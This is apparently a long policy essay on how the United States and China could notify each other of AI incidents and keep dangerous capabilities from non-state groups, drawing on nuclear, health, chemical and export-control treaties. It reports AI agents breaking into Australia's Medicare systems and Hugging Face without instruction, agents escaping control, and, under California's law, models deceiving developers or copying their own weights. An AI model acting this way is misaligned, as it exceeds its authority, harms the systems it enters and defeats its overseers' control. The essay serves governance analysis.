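The usual comparison for the US-China channel is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, recalled in his memoirs that his embassy gave its coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum for a direct teletype link, which would give both sides written words to translate and consider. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio route through Tangier as a reserve. Each government promised to keep its end working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its leader.

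The memorandum let the leaders decide when to use the line. They first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship. The message stopped one side from misreading the other, which is what Bessent wants his channel to do.

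A hotline is only a means of communication. The duty to warn came eight years after the line, in the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971. Its first three articles divide the matter in a way that carries over well to AI:

- Each side keeps up its own precautions against the accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons.
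- Each side notifies the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side whose weapon it is must try to render it harmless.
- Each side notifies the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create such a risk.

The third duty is the most useful one to copy, because it applies to a state that does not know what is happening. An AI version would let Beijing report an unidentified swarm of agents in a Chinese power company and ask whether anyone in America had lost control of one. Hugging Face was in roughly this position for five days in July. Bessent describes each side warning about its own models, which leaves this case out.

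The 1971 text also joins precautions to warnings, which Trump and Xi have so far kept separate. On 20 November, Bessent reported their understanding that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI. This precaution does not oblige either side to tell the other when it fails. It is broader than the one President Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons but appeared in the White House's written account of the meeting. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions are reserved for humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Such a commander might also need to explain to the other side, within minutes, that a drone acted on a faulty recommendation.

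Both Cold War agreements depended on the two governments owning the missiles and having their own officers watch over them. Johnson, for example, could find out where his aircraft were without relying on a company. Governments do not own and monitor AI systems in this way, so they may have to wait for a company to tell them about an incident before they can warn other states.

### The Convention on Early Notification

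Nuclear power stations are more like AI laboratories in this respect, since private companies run many of them. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, workers at the Forsmark power station in Sweden set off radiation alarms, and Swedish officials began asking questions. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening. Five months later, at a special session of the IAEA, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

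The duty applies when three conditions are all met. The accident must involve a facility or activity of the state, or of a person or company under its jurisdiction or control. Radioactive material must escape from it or be likely to escape. The release must also have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that could matter for radiological safety in another state. The negotiators set no numerical threshold for this last condition, so each government judges for itself whether a release could matter.

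The state must then notify "forthwith" the IAEA and the countries that the release has reached or may reach. It can notify those countries directly or through the IAEA. The first message gives the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state must promptly send further information as it obtains it: the facility involved, the presumed cause, the likely course of events, the quantity and composition of the release, the weather, the monitoring results and the protective measures outside the site. Each party also names a contact point, which must be reachable at all times.

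Much of this would work for AI with little change. A state would be responsible for telling other states about accidents at its private laboratories, whoever was at fault. It would send a short first message before anyone understood the cause, as Jason Kwon of OpenAI conceded his company should have done for Australia. Later, it would report which systems the AI agent had entered, whether it was still running, what it had copied and how to block it.

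Meteorologists can forecast where a radioactive cloud will drift, so the state knows roughly which countries to warn. There is no equivalent forecast for an AI agent with internet access, which can reach any country. OpenAI had to contact more than 100 organisations around the world. A convention for AI would probably need a central office that passes each notice to every member, as the IAEA can do for nuclear accidents.

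AI incidents also have no equivalent of Forsmark, the Swedish nuclear plant that detected fallout from Chernobyl. Sweden's instruments would have revealed the accident even if Moscow had stayed silent, and every government since has known that it can hide a large radioactive release for a day or two at most. Australia had no such instrument for detecting agents in its own computers and depended on OpenAI's email. A duty to notify other states "forthwith" is easier to evade when nobody else can detect the accident, so better detection by possible victims would improve notification as much as a treaty text would.

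### Four questions and 24 hours

The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Assembly revised in 2005 and which bind 196 countries, deal with the vagueness of "serious" by means of a short test. A government that learns of an unusual health event asks four questions:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
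4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

The government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if the answer to at least two of the questions is yes. It has 48 hours to assess an urgent report and then 24 hours to send the notice, through a national office that must be reachable at all times. For a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, it must notify the WHO of even a single case, regardless of the answers. The WHO may also act on unofficial reports and ask a government to verify them, and the government then has 24 hours to give at least a first reply.

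Covid-19 tested these rules. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China found a notice about cases of "viral pneumonia" on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The WHO asked for more information on 1 January 2020, and Chinese officials supplied it on 3 January. The provision for unofficial reports therefore worked, but China's reply came after the 24-hour deadline. A team in Shanghai published the virus's genome on 11 January. The Associated Press later reported that three government laboratories had already decoded it and that the authorities had held it back for more than a week.

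In *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response judged the formal procedures for notification and for declaring an emergency much too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus. It also found that few governments acted on the alarm when it came. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but many countries waited to see what would happen, and the panel called February a lost month.

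Both the rules and the people who applied them were partly to blame. Governments face no penalty for notifying late. To answer the fourth question, officials must predict the trade restrictions that their own notice may bring, which reminds them what they could lose by being honest. Still, the test gave outsiders a definite standard for judging China's conduct, whereas no agreed standard existed for judging OpenAI and Medicare.

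### The reports that would feed the channel

A government that wanted to apply such a test to AI would depend on what developers have to report at home. The European Union has the most detailed deadlines. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice of July 2025, which companies may sign as a way of showing that they comply, turns this into days from the moment the company learns that its model was involved:

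- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and a model that copies itself out;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the duty in the Act itself still applies to it. The Act sets separate deadlines of up to fifteen days for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine, but the EU has postponed most of the duties for such systems until December 2027 or later.

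Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

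The American laws define incidents much more narrowly than their deadlines might suggest. Under SB 53, the theft or alteration of model weights counts only if it causes death or injury, and the same applies to a loss of control over a model. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from one event. The last category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out the deception. New York's legislators amended their act to follow California's definitions closely.

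The reports also go to the wrong offices for diplomacy. California's emergency office may pass a report to the federal government but does not have to. The AI Office in Brussels receives notices about American models and has no duty to share them with the US government. European officials could quite possibly learn of an escape from a San Francisco laboratory before the Treasury did. The section on preventing harm covers what else these laws require of developers.

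### The Medicare breach against the clock

The four health questions need only small changes to apply to AI. "Public health" becomes the safety of people, property and essential services, and "spread" covers an agent reaching systems abroad or the same fault appearing there in other copies of it. The fourth question changes the most, as restrictions on travel and trade become restrictions on the model or its maker, or action against the state suspected of sending the agent.

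For the Medicare breach the answers come out as follows.

1. *Serious impact?* No. The agent took aggregate statistics and internal file names, as far as anyone has found.
2. *Unusual or unexpected?* Yes. Nobody had told a research agent to break into a government's computer.
3. *Risk of international spread?* Yes. It had already crossed a border, and OpenAI's agents went on to enter other systems.
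4. *Risk of restrictions or a hostile response?* Arguable in August. By November Australia was planning a regulator with power to impose penalties.

Two clear yes answers are enough, so under a rule like this the United States would have had to notify Australia even though the harm was small. A threshold based only on damage, like Chan's or SB 53's, would not have required notification.

The notice came 84 days after the breach, counting from 18 June, the date in California, or 83 days by the Australian calendar. Most deadlines would have started only when OpenAI discovered the breach, which it did by 12 August. The table uses 12 August as the assumed date of discovery and, for the health rule, as the assumed date on which OpenAI told the US government.

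| Rule | Time allowed | Latest date for the notice | Would it have covered the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention, adapted | "Forthwith" | No fixed date | Only if Washington judged the breach significant for Australia |
| Health Regulations, adapted | 48 hours to assess, 24 to notify | 15 August | Yes, on two answers |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August | No: not yet in force, and nobody came to harm |
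| EU code of practice | 5 days | 17 August | Doubtful: an internal model and a victim outside the EU |
| SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August | No: nobody came to harm |
| What OpenAI did | No deadline | 10 September | |

OpenAI missed every date in the table by at least two weeks. But 55 of the 84 days had passed before 12 August, and no deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened that period. If a company does not look at its logs, such a deadline never begins to run. A stricter deadline would therefore achieve less than it appears to unless somebody also requires the developer to monitor its agents while they run.

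The health test could stop requiring states to report AI incidents just as they became common. The first break-in of this kind would count as "unusual or unexpected", but the fiftieth probably would not. If agents kept entering foreign systems and doing little damage, the duty to notify would lapse. The Health Regulations avoid this problem for smallpox and SARS by listing diseases that states must always report. An AI rule could have a similar list. Obvious candidates would be an agent that copies its own weights to outside servers and any unauthorised entry into a hospital, a power grid or a nuclear command system.

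### Secrets and blame

Governments might refuse such a rule because a warning can reveal sensitive information. A notice that an American AI agent entered a Chinese bank's systems through an unknown flaw in common software would reveal the flaw to Beijing. Since 2021, Chinese law has required companies in China to report software flaws to the Ministry of Industry within 48 hours of learning of them. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso's *Sleight of Hand* (Atlantic Council, 2023) traces how such reports reach the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations. Chinese officials have similar reason to worry about the American agencies that do the same work. A notice can also reveal how capable an unreleased model is. Triolo told VOA that whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

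How much secret information a warning must contain depends on what the recipient needs to know. Australia needed to know which portal the agent had entered, when, through which flaw and what it had taken. OpenAI could provide all of this without describing how it had trained the model. Similarly, under the Early Notification Convention, states report the size of a release but not the design of the reactor, and they can mark information as confidential. Deciding what to share is harder when an agent is still at large. A state trying to shut it out would want to know how it gets in and hides, but that knowledge would also help someone build such an agent. Two rival states will probably never exchange it freely. They could still tell each other that an agent has escaped, which is the part of the warning that stops the other side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

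Blame is harder to deal with than secrecy. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 to the WHO on 24 November 2021, and Britain announced a halt to flights from the region the next day. The Health Regulations require countries to justify such measures, but this did little to help South Africa. Its foreign ministry complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at detecting variants. OpenAI had a similar experience in Australia after disclosing a small breach that the victim had missed. Within ten weeks, the company had faced a parliamentary inquiry and the prospect of a new regulator. The inquiry had good grounds, given how late the notice was, but another company's lawyers may conclude that OpenAI would have been better off saying nothing.

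States would have less to fear from warning each other if they agreed that a notice is not an admission of fault, or promised not to impose restrictions because of a notice alone. Neither commitment would bind a court hearing a victim's lawsuit. Customary law may also require states to warn each other, as the section on state responsibility discusses. If it does, staying silent would also expose a state to legal consequences, though a government can give them little weight while discovery is unlikely.

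The opposite abuse gets less attention. A state that had deliberately attacked a rival's power grid could use the channel to blame a runaway agent and express regret. The recipient could not check the claim, because neither government inspects the other's laboratories. After the Hugging Face breach, METR's staff spent days inside OpenAI and could publish what they found, which gave outsiders some reason to believe that no person had ordered the attack. But the Chinese government would have to decide whether to believe a report from an American organisation, and the United States has no prospect of sending inspectors to a laboratory in Hangzhou. Until the two countries have some comparable way to check such claims, whether one believes the other's report of an accident will depend mostly on their relations at the time.

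## Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state groups

Two rival governments can face a common threat from non-state groups even if they doubt each other's accounts of accidents. A ransom gang with a capable AI model could attack hospitals in Guangdong as easily as in Texas. Even if a state gains when someone else weakens its rival, the gang could attack that state next, and an epidemic that began in one country would soon reach the other. Kyle Chan, in a Brookings collection of essays by American and Chinese scholars, points out that a group could also disguise an attack on one country so that it seemed to come from the other.

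Agreement in this area also requires smaller concessions than in others. Zheng Lefeng, another contributor to the collection, observes that the aim is to keep the most dangerous capabilities from third parties, which leaves both countries free to develop their own AI. This matters because both governments reject a slowdown.

### The Beijing protocol and the Brookings proposals

The protocol against misuse that Bessent announced in Beijing on 14 May was largely a response to Mythos. AsiaOne reports that officials feared criminals or terrorists would use the model to disrupt the financial system. The Treasury was already working with the eleven largest American banks to fix the weaknesses Mythos exposed, and planned to do the same with smaller banks. Bessent said the United States would put in "US best practices, US values" and then take them to the world.

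The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international authority. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading further. China could easily see a protocol of American values, from a country determined to keep its lead, as a similar attempt.

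Chan's proposals give China a larger role. He suggests common American and Chinese guidelines on what models may output about cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which a group refused by one country's model turns to a laxer one from the other. He would also have the two countries share information on people who try to misuse models, including examples of their prompts and patterns of behaviour, and set up the emergency channel that Bessent later proposed.

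Common guidelines would work well for models that people use through a company's website, because the company can enforce them. Sharing information is more delicate. America and China have exchanged some police intelligence on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs, but China's security services define threats broadly, so an American official would have to consider whether a person on a Chinese list was a hacker or a dissident. Sharing protective technology is also awkward. Hatz cites Ding's study of American co-operation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, which found that more complex technologies required more trust because each side risked exposing its secrets.

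Qi Haotian, another contributor, recommends small, parallel steps, such as each country adopting similar restrictions on how AI models answer chemical and biological questions, because these build habits of co-operation without a grand agreement. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings, also a contributor, thinks the proposals are sensible but doubts they will be enough while the major powers use the same technologies against each other. Neither view is a reason to do nothing, but O'Hanlon's doubt is harder to answer after a year in which Washington accused Chinese firms of copying American models and tightened its chip controls.

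### How a duty on states becomes a duty on firms

The main international rule on keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors is Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in April 2004. Less than three months earlier, the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had confessed to passing nuclear technology to other countries. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds all member states without their having to sign it. Its first three paragraphs contain the main duties, and each has a fairly natural counterpart for AI.

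| Paragraph | What every state must do | A possible version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give no support to non-state actors who try to acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Give no models, computing power or other support to groups that plan attacks with AI |
| 2 | Pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, hold, transfer or use such weapons, or to help or finance those who do | Make it a crime to steal model weights, or to adapt a model for such attacks |
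| 3 | Account for and secure related materials, protect them physically, police borders and control exports | Require developers to secure weights and check customers, and license exports of the most dangerous models |

A German company that makes pumps suitable for enriching uranium deals with the German export office, which can refuse it a licence, and with a prosecutor if it ships the pumps anyway. It doesn't deal with the Security Council. The Council's resolution places a duty on states, and each state imposes that duty on firms through laws it chooses itself. A committee of the Council collects reports on these laws but can't inspect or punish. How well the resolution works therefore depends on how competent each state's officials are.

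At the 2024 Seoul AI summit, ministers suggested that models able to help generate weapons should comply with the resolution and with the chemical and biological conventions, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*. The resolution's existing text already covers some of this. Paragraph 2 covers help with a biological weapon, whether from a person or through a chatbot. Paragraph 3 covers "related materials", which include technology on a state's own control list that someone could use to design such a weapon. If a government listed the weights of a model with that ability, a lawyer could argue that the resolution already required the government to have them secured. No settled reading supports this yet, and the resolution does not cover cyberattacks.

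A new resolution on AI would have a practical advantage over a treaty, because the United States and China both have vetoes in the Council and their agreement could make it much easier to bind every other state. But the resolution would fit poorly with Bessent's division of labour, which leaves a laboratory's security to the laboratory. A rule like paragraph 3 would oblige the United States to have and enforce a law on laboratory security.

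States could also exploit a gap in a rule of this kind. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state. A hacking contractor who works for a ministry could claim to fall outside that definition, and so could the spies in Anthropic's 2025 case if China did sponsor them.

### Why a missing copy leaves no gap

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept *safeguards*, the inspections by which the IAEA detects the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards follow a cycle of four steps:

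1. The state declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it.
2. Each plant keeps accounts of what arrives, what leaves and what remains.
3. Inspectors count and weigh the material, take samples, and check seals and cameras.
4. The agency reports a suspected breach to its Board, which can refer it to the Security Council.

In these accounts, the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, should equal the closing stock. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for". The agency knows roughly how large a difference matters because it treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as about enough for a bomb. The treaty is aimed at states, but the accounts also help a government notice a theft. Zheng credits decades of such controls, along with national duties and a shared horror of nuclear terrorism, with keeping nuclear weapons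 from non-state groups.

An AI company can easily declare to its government which models it has and where it keeps them. But material accounting would not reveal a theft, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place. The opening and closing stocks would still match, with no material unaccounted for.

A developer can still monitor its outgoing data for signs that someone is stealing a model's weights. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills two terabytes, and sending that over a line of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. Limits on outgoing traffic and alarms on unusual transfers may therefore help detect a theft in progress. These measures protect only the place where the weights are now stored, whereas a nuclear inspector who finds a shortfall can start looking for missing material that somebody still has to hide.

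The inspection exemptions in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also make it a poor model for AI. The five nuclear-weapon states it recognises, which include the United States and China, accept some inspections voluntarily but don't have to open all their civilian nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement for AI would exempt the two countries with most of the frontier laboratories from full inspection.

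Inspectors can also miss violations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines the IAEA, the chemical and biological weapons conventions, the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports and the START treaties on nuclear arms. It describes how an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspections confirmed a breach only afterwards. The IAEA could then refer Iran to the Security Council, but it could not impose sanctions itself.

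### Poisons and germs

Chemicals resemble AI more closely than uranium does, because thousands of private companies handle them for ordinary purposes. Chlorine, for example, is used to purify drinking water but was also used to kill soldiers in 1915. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore bans toxic chemicals according to their intended use. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted use, such as medicine or industry, and keeps types and quantities that fit that use.

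The Chemical Weapons Convention supplements its ban with three lists, called schedules, that sort chemicals by their danger and commercial uses. Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no civilian use, is in the first, and phosgene, which factories use to make plastics, is in the third. Companies declare production above set amounts, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit some of their plants. Each member state must pass criminal laws that apply the ban to people and firms, and name a national authority to deal with the OPCW.

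The ban by purpose would be easy to apply to AI, because a law does not have to define what a model is to forbid anyone from using one to prepare a biological attack. Industry inspection is also encouraging, since companies with trade secrets have tolerated visits from foreign inspectors.

Schedules of controlled items are harder to draw up for AI models than for chemicals. Sarin is always the same molecule, but a model's abilities change when somebody trains it further or gives it better tools. Lawmakers tend to use size instead. For example, China's draft export rules of October 2026 use the number of parameters, the amount of computing in training and a place among the world's ten best models. The ranking is an odd measure of danger, because a model that can help to attack a power grid will drop off the list when ten better ones appear, even though it is no safer than before.

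Member states can also demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory. The suspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice, and Wasil and colleagues note that it has no right to refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection. No member has ever asked for one. If the inspectors found nothing, the accuser would look foolish, and the accused might demand an inspection in return. A similar right to inspect AI laboratories might go unused for the same reasons, but its existence could still make a state more careful.

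After joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, Syria openly broke it by continuing to use chemical weapons. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia blocked stronger action in the Security Council.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. Like its chemical counterpart, it defines what it bans by purpose and requires each state to apply the ban within its territory. States send yearly reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks to a support unit, which had three full-time staff in 2024. The Soviet Union was a party when it built Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 employees. Two scientists who defected, in 1989 and 1992, revealed the programme's extent. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol on verification, saying that violators could still hide their work at undeclared sites.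 Wasil and colleagues also mention US concern about protecting companies' proprietary information.

O'Hanlon groups AI with biology because neither computers nor biological laboratories have the large, distinctive footprint that makes arms control easier. But building a virus requires physical supplies, and O'Hanlon favours screening people who seek to use advanced DNA synthesis. This screening works whether the plan came from a closed AI model, an open one or a library.

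The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 it used a harmless vaccine strain. Two years later it killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground with impure sarin. If AI supplies the skill that the sect lacked, preventing such attacks will depend more on controlling the ingredients.

### Export lists and the counting of chips

Forty-two states co-ordinate their controls on exports of arms and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996. They agree on two lists of items to control and exchange information on sales and refusals, but each state decides for itself whether to grant a licence. China is not a member. Russia, which is a member, has used the consensus rule to obstruct changes to the lists, and the other members have no formal way to expel it.

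The lists have a more basic weakness for AI because, as the Centre for Future Generations notes, both Wassenaar and the EU's export regulation exclude software "generally available to the public". This exclusion is reasonable for a spreadsheet program, but it means that publishing a model removes it from control. Export licensing depends on officials being able to check the buyer, which they can't do when anyone can download the model.

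Chips and large data centres are AI's closest equivalent to a material that can be counted. A few companies make the most advanced chips, and training a frontier model takes many thousands of them. Hatz finds that several authors therefore treat chips as the counterpart of uranium and plutonium. Sastry and colleagues, whose work she reviews, note that the comparison is limited because chips emit no radiation for a detector to pick up and because publishing a trained model can undermine controls on the hardware.

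American chip controls have concentrated on shipments to China. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's export bureau extended them to companies that rent computing power abroad (BIS, 2026). The National Security Council and Bessent's Treasury directed the drafting, so the Treasury was responsible for both the chip rule and the talks on shared dangers.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give companies from China, Macau or certain other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750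 such chips.

Like nuclear safeguards, the rule still applies after delivery. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre may need a new authorisation for chips it has already installed if it starts renting them to a restricted company. Data centres must know who owns their customers, and a customer's refusal to tell them counts as a warning sign. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts whether current law supports all of the rule, since Congress has not passed a bill that would have supplied the authority. The bureau also used to say that renting out computing power was not an export.

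Controls like this can slow a company that wants to train a rival to the best models. China's draft sets one of its thresholds at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and 750 H100s, running at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, would need more than ten years to perform that many. But the gang in this section's opening example doesn't want to train a model. The two-terabyte model described earlier would fit in the memory of about thirty H100s, which a criminal could rent through a respectable-looking firm. Washington designed the rule to identify Chinese-owned customers, not criminals, though the same paperwork could in principle be used for both. Chips are the easiest part of AI to count, but controlling them therefore helps much more in the contest with China than in the joint effort against non-state groups.

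### Models that anyone can download

Every control described so far depends on someone holding the model and being able to keep it from others. The publisher of an open-weight model deliberately gives up that ability, and users can then remove the model's restrictions by training it further.

How much this matters depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that they trailed the best closed models by about three months on average, on a general index of ability. Statements from 2026 mostly describe a narrow gap without measuring it. Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* mentions American worries about Chinese open models that are nearly as powerful as American ones and much cheaper. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, describes Zhipu's GLM-5.2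 as rapidly closing the gap. Bessent's figure of 80% or 90% is hard to interpret. A bank needs to know whether a model can find the flaw in its software, and an average over many tasks doesn't show that.

The lag before open models match restricted ones is better understood as time for defence. When Mythos found flaws in banking software, banks began repairing them while its developer still controlled access to the model. Once an open model has the same skill, anyone can use it to find the flaws that remain. A few months may be enough for eleven large banks in direct contact with the Treasury, but probably not for a rural hospital.

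### What Beijing and Washington do about open models

China's policy has moved towards control without abandoning openness. In July, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss export limits and tougher penalties for the theft of AI technology. Later that month, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that countries must encourage open source, and his next point was that AI must be secure and controllable. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warns against considering only the first point and thinks Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

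On 16 October China's Commerce Ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list, including the weights of the most powerful models. A spokesperson said one reason was the risk that non-state actors would attack critical infrastructure (*China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, The Straits Times, 2026). *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) gives the thresholds as 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, two trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten. Reports differ on whether a model must also have been trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or the economy.

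The draft has wide exceptions. It leaves out technology that is already public, provides for streamlined and sometimes automatic licences for open-source exports, and does not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps. A gang abroad could therefore keep using a covered model online, where the company at least has a chance of noticing. It is also unclear when a model counts as exported. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists licensing a technology abroad among the acts that companies had to register from the day of the announcement, before the rules were final. Publishing a model's weights under a licence open to anyone might count as licensing it abroad.

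For now, the draft's main effect is to give Beijing the power to stop releases, rather than to stop any. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads it as a demonstration that China could cut off the supply of open models. That power would be as useful against Japan as against terrorists. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government helped fund, is built on a DeepSeek model, and Singapore's flagship model on Alibaba's Qwen.

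Within about a month of Beijing's proposal to control exports of model weights, the United States formally dropped its own control on them. The November chip rule also cancelled the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, though not of published ones. The government had never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

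Bessent wants American companies to release more open models. *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) reports that he presented them to Congress as a way to push back against Chinese firms. The argument is that fewer people will choose Chinese models if good American ones are free to download. Neither this argument nor his worry about regulatory capture addresses misuse, and an American open model would be just as useful to a gang as a Chinese one. The talks with China are meant to cover open models too, and Reuters' *Bessent says US open to discussing shared AI risks with China* (2026) quotes him as wanting to avoid a "bifurcation of our two systems". He has not said at what level of ability, if any, an American company should stop publishing its models.

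There is also a good safety case for openness. METR needed OpenAI's permission to study the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but any researcher can examine a published model. A small hospital can use one to search for flaws in its software without sending its data to a company abroad. Most known incidents in 2026 involved closed systems, and the spies Anthropic caught in 2025 were using a closed model. Qi also warns that broad restrictions would leave developing countries further behind.

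However, Anthropic could close the spies' accounts, whereas nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been downloaded. This seems a decisive reason not to publish the weights of a model that would substantially help someone to start an epidemic, but a much weaker one for a model that adds little to what attackers already have. A workable compromise would be for the developer of a model that is good at finding software flaws to offer it first to banks, hospitals and software companies, and publish the weights once they had made their repairs. The delay only helps if rivals in the other country also observe it, so it would be a sensible subject for the protocol Bessent announced in May.

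### Copying a model by asking it questions

A company can copy the abilities of even a closed model without stealing its weights, through *distillation*, the training of one model on another's answers. The company sends a strong model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This requires only accounts with the service, and border checks do not detect it.

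On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of copying Claude, Gemini and Grok through distillation since at least late 2024. According to Bloomberg, the agencies said this involved billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) across millions of exchanges, and that the Chinese government may have known. Yeni Şafak reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent told Congress distillation was "a polite scientific word for steal". SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reports that he had already made that threat in July. The accusation does not show how much of the Chinese models' strength came from copying and how much from their makers' own work.

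Non-state groups could get dangerous capabilities from distilled copies of restricted models. For example, a Chinese company could distil an American company's restricted model and publish the result, and a gang could then download it. The copy may not have the original's restrictions, because the company that makes it decides what it will refuse. Distillation also gives defenders less time to prepare before these capabilities spread.

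Asking an AI model a large number of questions can make it easier to build a copy. Weapons treaties offer no good equivalent, because equipment such as nuclear centrifuges can't be copied this way. The practical defence is closer to a bank's checks against money laundering. The developer verifies customers, looks for many accounts sending similar questions, and tells other developers what it finds. Washington accuses some companies of such copying, and Beijing wants those companies to succeed, so the two governments are opponents on this issue. However, China discussed penalties for AI theft in July, which suggests that it now has models of its own to protect. A gang that stole from both countries would give them a reason to share information.

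### How much of the weapons model carries over

Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, contrasting the inspections behind the nuclear and chemical agreements with the biological convention, which failed to detect Biopreparat. Their evidence is good, but it concerns governments that cheated: Iran, Syria, Russia and the Soviet Union. When a criminal group gets hold of a dangerous model, its host government may only have been careless or short of police. Resolution 1540 was made for that problem, and it works through national laws without international inspectors. Inspection is likely to matter more for a treaty that limits what states' own laboratories build. A later section discusses this along with the verification of computing power.

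Hatz is less interested in finding a treaty to copy. Most of the writers she reviews who discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress how poorly it fits software that spreads easily and changes fast. She argues that the comparison is still useful for understanding why a nuclear method would fail for AI. The failure of accounting, for example, shifts attention from where the copies are to the people who use them, the physical supplies they need and the security of unpublished weights.

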